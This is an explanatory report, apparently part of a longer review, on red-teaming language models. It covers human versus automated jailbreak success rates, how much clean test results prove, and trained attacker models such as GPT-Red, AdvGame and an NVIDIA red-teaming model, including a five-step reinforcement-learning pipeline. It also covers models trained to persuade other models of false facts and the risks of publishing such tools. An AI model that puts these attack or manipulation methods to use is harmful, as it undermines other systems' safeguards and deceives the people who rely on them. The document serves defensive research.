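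The fourth defence, Cygnet, had withstood every automated attack in its developers' tests, but people broke it on 70% of requests. They succeeded 52% of the time against a defence that had done worse in automated tests. The defence that does better in automated tests is therefore not always the one that people find harder to break.

But people could hold a conversation, while the automated methods had to succeed in a single turn. Up to three people could also try each request, for up to 30 minutes each. The human success rate reflects both human skill and the benefit of several turns, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two rates.

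By July 2026 the result had reversed, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios while people succeeded in 13%. This time the model may have had the advantage, because it could query the target repeatedly. Neither study shows whether people or models attack better when given the same time, information and number of tries.

### How much a clean result proves

Even a test with no recorded successes leaves some doubt, and how much depends partly on its size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. The calculation compares a model with an elevated failure rate, $p_u$, to one with an acceptable rate, $p_s$. If neither the prompts nor the replies depend on one another, the relative probability of seeing no failures in $n$ prompts is

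$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

If the ratio of two models' chances of passing a test without any failures is near 1, a pass is little evidence of which model was tested. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to pass as one that fails 1% of the time. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. It would take about 4,600 prompts to make the safer model ten times as likely to pass. Passing a small test can therefore be good evidence that a model doesn't have common failures, but it is very little evidence about rare ones.

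A high success rate doesn't by itself make an attacker a good test. An attacker needs far fewer trials if it breaks unsafe models much more often than safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failure against a new model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the attacker broke 85% of safe models instead of 10%, the same failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5.

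GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against nearly every model tested up to GPT-5.5, but rarely against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red might have a low success rate against it even if it were unsafe.

### What a convincing report would contain

A developer who claims that training made a model resistant should test it with an attacker that played no part in the training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues partly did this by taking test messages from another research group, although the messages used familiar kinds of appeal. OpenAI relied mostly on GPT-Red to test GPT-5.6, but for GPT-6 Astra it took half of each jailbreak test from an attacker whose messages it had not used in training.

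The tasks should also be new to the model. OpenAI did this best, by holding tasks out of GPT-5.6's prompt-injection training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested their trivia-trained model on common-sense questions. Kaur adds that test inputs should represent those the model will receive in use. Of the seven cases, the attack on OpenAI's vending machine comes closest to this, because the machine already served real customers.

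None of the seven cases compares people and models on equal budgets. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, so matching budgets is feasible, at least between models. A fair comparison with people would give both sides the same number of submissions and practice queries, the same feedback and a stated amount of time. It would also report success after one attempt, after ten and so on, because readers can't tell from a single total how much success depends on persistence.

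The report should also give the judge's error rates, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend listing separately for each target and attack method whenever they might differ. Hagendorff and colleagues checked their judges against their own ratings of 100 replies, a useful check but too small to measure rare errors on each of nine targets. Li and colleagues had a second person review every jailbreak that a red-teamer reported as fully successful, then applied a model judge as a final filter. This guards against false positives but can't recover successes that the red-teamers overlooked.

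Tests of ordinary ability and over-refusal measure the side effects of added resistance. The warden study measured them with honest advisers, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues with true corrections, and Zeng and colleagues with a test of general helpfulness. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal but has not published the scores, and Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure the side effects of their defence.

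An outside evaluator has less reason to choose a flattering test. Zeng, Meincke, Hagendorff and their colleagues all tested other organisations' models, so they were outside evaluators of those models, though not of their own methods. Wachowiak and colleagues evaluated their own warden but registered their hypotheses and study plan in advance, which made it harder to change the main measure after seeing the results. Tan and colleagues tested balanced training as outside evaluators. The closest thing to an outside test of GPT-Red is the test of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI's help.

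## The risk of producing reusable manipulation techniques

Research with attacker models produces attack messages, lists of tactics, trained attackers, the environments used to train them, and published methods, all of which other people could use. The risk from each depends on how long it stays useful, who has the skill and hardware to use it, and whether its makers can keep it private.

### What the research leaves behind

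| Material | How long it stays useful | Who could use it | How easily its makers can withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Until the target's developer trains against them, or indefinitely if the target never changes | Anyone who can copy text | Easily before publication, not afterwards |
| Lists of tactics | Years | Anyone who can write the messages or get a model to write them | Hardly at all, since most tactics come from public research |
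| Trained attackers | Until new targets learn to resist them | Anyone with the model's weights and a computer that can run it | Easily, unless the weights leak |
| Training environments | As long as the tasks resemble real use | Teams that can train models | Easily |
| Published methods | Longest, because they can produce new attackers | Teams that can train models | Only by not publishing, and others may find the same method |

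A single prompt takes the least skill to use, but a developer can train the next model against it. OpenAI's technical paper prints eight randomly chosen attacks by GPT-Red, each with responses from an older model and GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so these examples probably give little help to someone attacking that model. They are more useful against older models.

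Lists of tactics stay useful for longer. The catalogue that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024 still supplied effective prompts for Mondal and colleagues in 2026. Keeping the catalogue secret would achieve little, because its tactics came from published research on people. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) listed 15 unethical strategies, including deception and emotional manipulation. They also produced 472 unethical persuasion tasks and made their code and data public for research.

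Their list is also useful for defence. A model judge used it to record which strategies eight persuader models had used on another model, and the judge's assessments were 92.6% accurate in a human check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in the ones it accepted, which a count of refusals alone would not have shown.

A trained attacker model can write new messages when the old ones stop working, and its user needs no skill in persuasion. A developer can keep the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, on its own servers, but can't take them back if they leak.

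Training environments contain tasks, simulated tools and scoring programs. They can train a defender as well as an attacker, so releasing them could help smaller developers protect their models. Withholding them mostly affects teams without their own training tasks, because another large developer could adapt the tasks it already has, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red.

The value of a published method depends on how much it costs to repeat. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender at the same time. Each run used small open models and took at most 48 hours on 16 high-end processors. A university group could afford such a run, but not one on GPT-Red's scale.

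### Transfer between models

An attack that works on one model may fail on another, as the early experiment with nine defenders in "OpenAI's GPT-Red" showed. OpenAI also took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against GPT models that had not been used in that training. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The paper gives this ratio without the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how dangerous the stored attacks are to any one model.

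These two results are compatible. An attack tuned to one defender's weakness can fail on an equally strong defender with a different weakness. An older model probably has more weaknesses, so more of the stored attacks will work on it. Imperfect transfer does little to stop an attacker with a large collection of attacks, who can try each one and keep those that work.

AdvGame shows how much a model's own training matters. Paulus and colleagues gave their trained attackers ten attempts at each harmful request in a standard test set. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Self-RedTeam is an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

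| Target's safety training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | 55.6% | 34.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 15.9% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 9.7% |

AdvGame's attackers broke the original Qwen model about five times as often as the version trained against them. Some of this gap may be specific to those attackers, but the AdvGame defenders also resisted other attack methods. PAIR, for example, succeeded on 45.0% of requests with the original Qwen model and 7.2% with the AdvGame version.

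Older and open models that never receive such training remain exposed. A company that hosts an old model can retire it or add a filter, but it can't do this for a copy that someone has downloaded. The person running that copy has to replace it or add protection, and may not know that a new attack exists.

Withholding old attacks wouldn't fully protect these copies, because Panfilov and colleagues' trend implies that stronger attackers will find new ones.

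### NVIDIA's attacker for any goal

Most trained attackers learn from a filter for unsafe content and therefore specialise in whatever the filter detects. In April 2026, a team at NVIDIA described an attacker meant to work towards any goal that a user states in ordinary language. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained it in five steps:

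1. The researchers state a goal, such as getting the target to insult someone.
2. A large open model, Qwen3 235B, writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for judging success.
3. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3 8B, receives an example and a disguise and writes a message.
4. The target replies, and a judge model applies the checklist.
5. Reinforcement learning gives the attacker a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

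The team trained the attacker on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive content. It then tested the attacker on six new goals, all about code, including getting the target to write malware or recommend software packages that don't exist. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| New | 20.9% | 29.4% |

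These figures are for the version that did best in validation, which used only the training goals. Another version reached 37.8% on the new goals. The untrained model received the same detailed instructions, so training added about 8 to 17 percentage points on goals the attacker had not practised.

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because a model judged success on the training goals, while programs called detectors judged it on the new ones. For some new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training, because the second step had changed the goal so much that the detector no longer tested for it. Detectors can also overcount successes. In the team's earlier experiments with single goals, the malware detector checked only whether the reply contained code, so a recorded success didn't mean that the target had written working malware.

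The attacker can therefore accept any goal, but its skill only partly transfers to new ones. Longer training improved its results on familiar goals, while its success on some new goals peaked earlier in training. A malicious user with an unusual aim would gain something from this attacker, but much less than one would expect from the 85% figure.

Safety training does little to stop a capable team from turning an open model into an attacker. Qwen3 8B had received safety training, and reinforcement learning still made it an effective attacker. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with the refusals removed. Such versions are available to download.

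The paper describes the method in detail, including the goals, the reward values and templates for the instructions. The models and software the team used are all available to download. The paper's list of them doesn't include the trained attacker, but a team with suitable hardware could probably rebuild it.

Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that attack methods can be used for good or bad purposes, but argue that, on balance, knowledge of these methods and access to red-teaming tools help developers make models less vulnerable. Their experiments measured how much the attacker improved, but didn't test this claim. They left training a defender on the attacks to future work.

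### Training models to be more persuasive

Two studies from 2025 trained models to persuade other models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to win another model's support for a disputed claim. The target model rated its support from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation, and the persuader's reward was the change in that rating.

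The study draws on a theory of persuasion in which a speaker influences a rational listener by choosing which information to reveal. Cheng and You say they focus on truthful persuasion, but the reward depended only on how far the target's position moved, so a convincing falsehood would have been rewarded as much as a good reason.

The table shows the average movement after three rounds, in points on the seven-point scale, for one of the two training methods they tried.

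| Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The improvement carried over to two models not used in training, so the persuader had not just learned the quirks of one target. But the trained model was still weak. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved the same Llama target by 1.27 points, more than three times as far. Someone who wants a persuasive model could therefore gain more by choosing a larger one than by training a small one in this way.

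Cheng and You also recruited 45 people to read 149 conversations and judge whether the target's changes of opinion were reasonable. Their judgments suggest that the target behaved plausibly. Nobody tried to persuade the readers, so their judgments don't show whether the same messages would have persuaded them.

The other study, *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained three open models to convince a listener model of false facts. For each fact, the persuader wrote messages using several of 11 tactics, such as appeals to authority, flattery and scarcity. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make the persuader more likely to produce the messages that had worked than those that had failed. They trained on 3,000 facts and tested on another 1,919.

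The paper's abstract says this significantly increased persuasion, but the results are mixed. When the models chose their own tactics, Llama's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.4% to 40.8%. When the researchers told the models which tactic to use, Llama improved with all 11 and Falcon with 10, but Qwen did worse with 7. Flattery produced the largest gain, raising Llama's success rate from 20.8% to 33.5%. Ju and colleagues have made their code public.

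Neither study shows that training made a model better at persuading people, and the evidence in "Testing a model that warns people of manipulation" suggests that gains against simulated users may not carry over to real ones. But models can already manipulate people without such training, so the risk to people doesn't depend on these methods.

Individual tactics also differ in how well they would carry over from models to people. GPT-Red's imitation of a target's private reasoning has no obvious use against a person, while false authority works on people but is already familiar to fraudsters. A tactic that works on both models and people is therefore likely to be known already, and publishing it again would give attackers little that they couldn't find elsewhere.

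### Arguments for publishing

Publication lets other researchers check a method and improve on it. Self-RedTeam's developers had released their code and trained models, so Paulus and colleagues could compare it with AdvGame. They downloaded the Qwen version and used the code to train a Llama version. Without these, they would have had to rely on figures from a different test. Outside researchers can't make this kind of comparison with GPT-Red.

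Publishing an attack lets other developers protect their models, but only if they have the means and the time. A developer who is about to train a new model can add the attack to the training data, but someone running an old open model may never do so. Publication can therefore help the developer of the new model while harming the old model's users.

Another argument is that secrecy achieves little because others will find the same attacks. The best example is GPT-Red's imitation of a target's reasoning, which OpenAI first presented as a type of attack its researchers had not seen before. After MIT Technology Review reported on GPT-Red, a second team told the magazine that they had found a very similar attack at about the same time. They had used it in a winning entry for a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, one of its open models.

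OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version of the tactic before the other team first described theirs in a blog post. OpenAI then updated its paper to credit concurrent work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell. Whichever team found it first, the tactic would have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing about GPT-Red.

But one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Outsiders don't know how many tactics only GPT-Red has found. The second team was also taking part in a contest to find new attacks, so its success is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal would discover. Even a short period of secrecy can be valuable if the developer uses it to train a more resistant model.

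The argument is even weaker for trained attackers. GPT-Red can produce new attacks for each target and scenario, and a team doesn't gain that ability by independently finding a single tactic, as the second team did.

### Arguments for withholding

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that malicious users can't get the attack abilities GPT-Red was trained to have. This is a strong reason to withhold the weights, because no other developer had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Releasing it would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders would have needed time to train new models.

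The restriction also means that OpenAI's own models benefit from GPT-Red while other developers have to build their own attackers or use weaker ones. Giving other developers controlled access would help them without releasing the weights to everyone, although each additional user would increase the chance of a leak.

Withholding an attacker model works only if others can't easily build an equivalent. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review that training such a model from the published idea would not be trivial. The team had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with OpenAI's computing resources. He has an interest in saying this, but the scale of the training supports his claim.

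AdvGame shows that a weaker attacker takes far fewer resources. Its attackers broke small open models on a third to just over half of requests, although Paulus and colleagues did not test them on leading commercial models. Withholding GPT-Red may therefore protect well-defended models for some time, but it protects small open models much less, because weaker attackers can already break them.

Paulus and colleagues recommend keeping attack prompts, training records and saved versions of the attacker in controlled settings, for authorised testing only. But their abstract links to public code, and anyone with that code, the open models and enough processors could produce a similar attacker in about two days. Their advice would stop people who can only copy a prompt or download a finished model, but not a team that can train its own.

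A developer could also avoid creating a strong attacker. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen defender against an attacker that learned to write in the right format but not to attack more effectively. The table gives success rates for fixed attacks from three test sets.

| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original release | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
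| Against the attacker that did not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Against the attacker that improved | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training against the weaker attacker provided most of the protection. Training against the stronger one made almost no difference on HarmBench but halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Both benchmarks tested fixed attacks on a small model, and a trained attacker may matter more against people who adapt. Still, a team working on a small model could reasonably start with an untrained attacker and train a stronger one only if tests show that the defender needs it.

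### Safeguards in use

The most basic safeguard is to use separate models for the attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam used a single model for both roles. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe to release as a defender. With separate models, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private. Separation also improves training, because a single model may learn to refuse to attack, leaving the defender without attacks to train on.

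Simulation limits the harm that testing itself can do. GPT-Red trained on simulated private information, and a simulated vending machine let it practise without disrupting real orders. But success in a simulation doesn't confirm that an attack works on the real system.

With staged disclosure, researchers tell the people responsible for a system about a weakness before they tell the public. In December 2025, OpenAI said it similarly aimed to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent before attackers could use them. OpenAI published its account of the vending machine attack while the new safeguards were still being tested. That carried little risk for an office vending machine, but for an agent that handled payments or medical records, waiting until the fix worked would be safer.

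Researchers can also publish their results without the prompts and share those only on request, as Hagendorff and colleagues did. This keeps the material from casual users, but most readers then can't check whether the judges scored the replies correctly. OpenAI's eight printed examples show readers what the attacks look like, but also give them working attacks to copy. Printing only attacks that no longer work on any widely used model would be safer, but developers can't easily confirm that for copies other people have downloaded.
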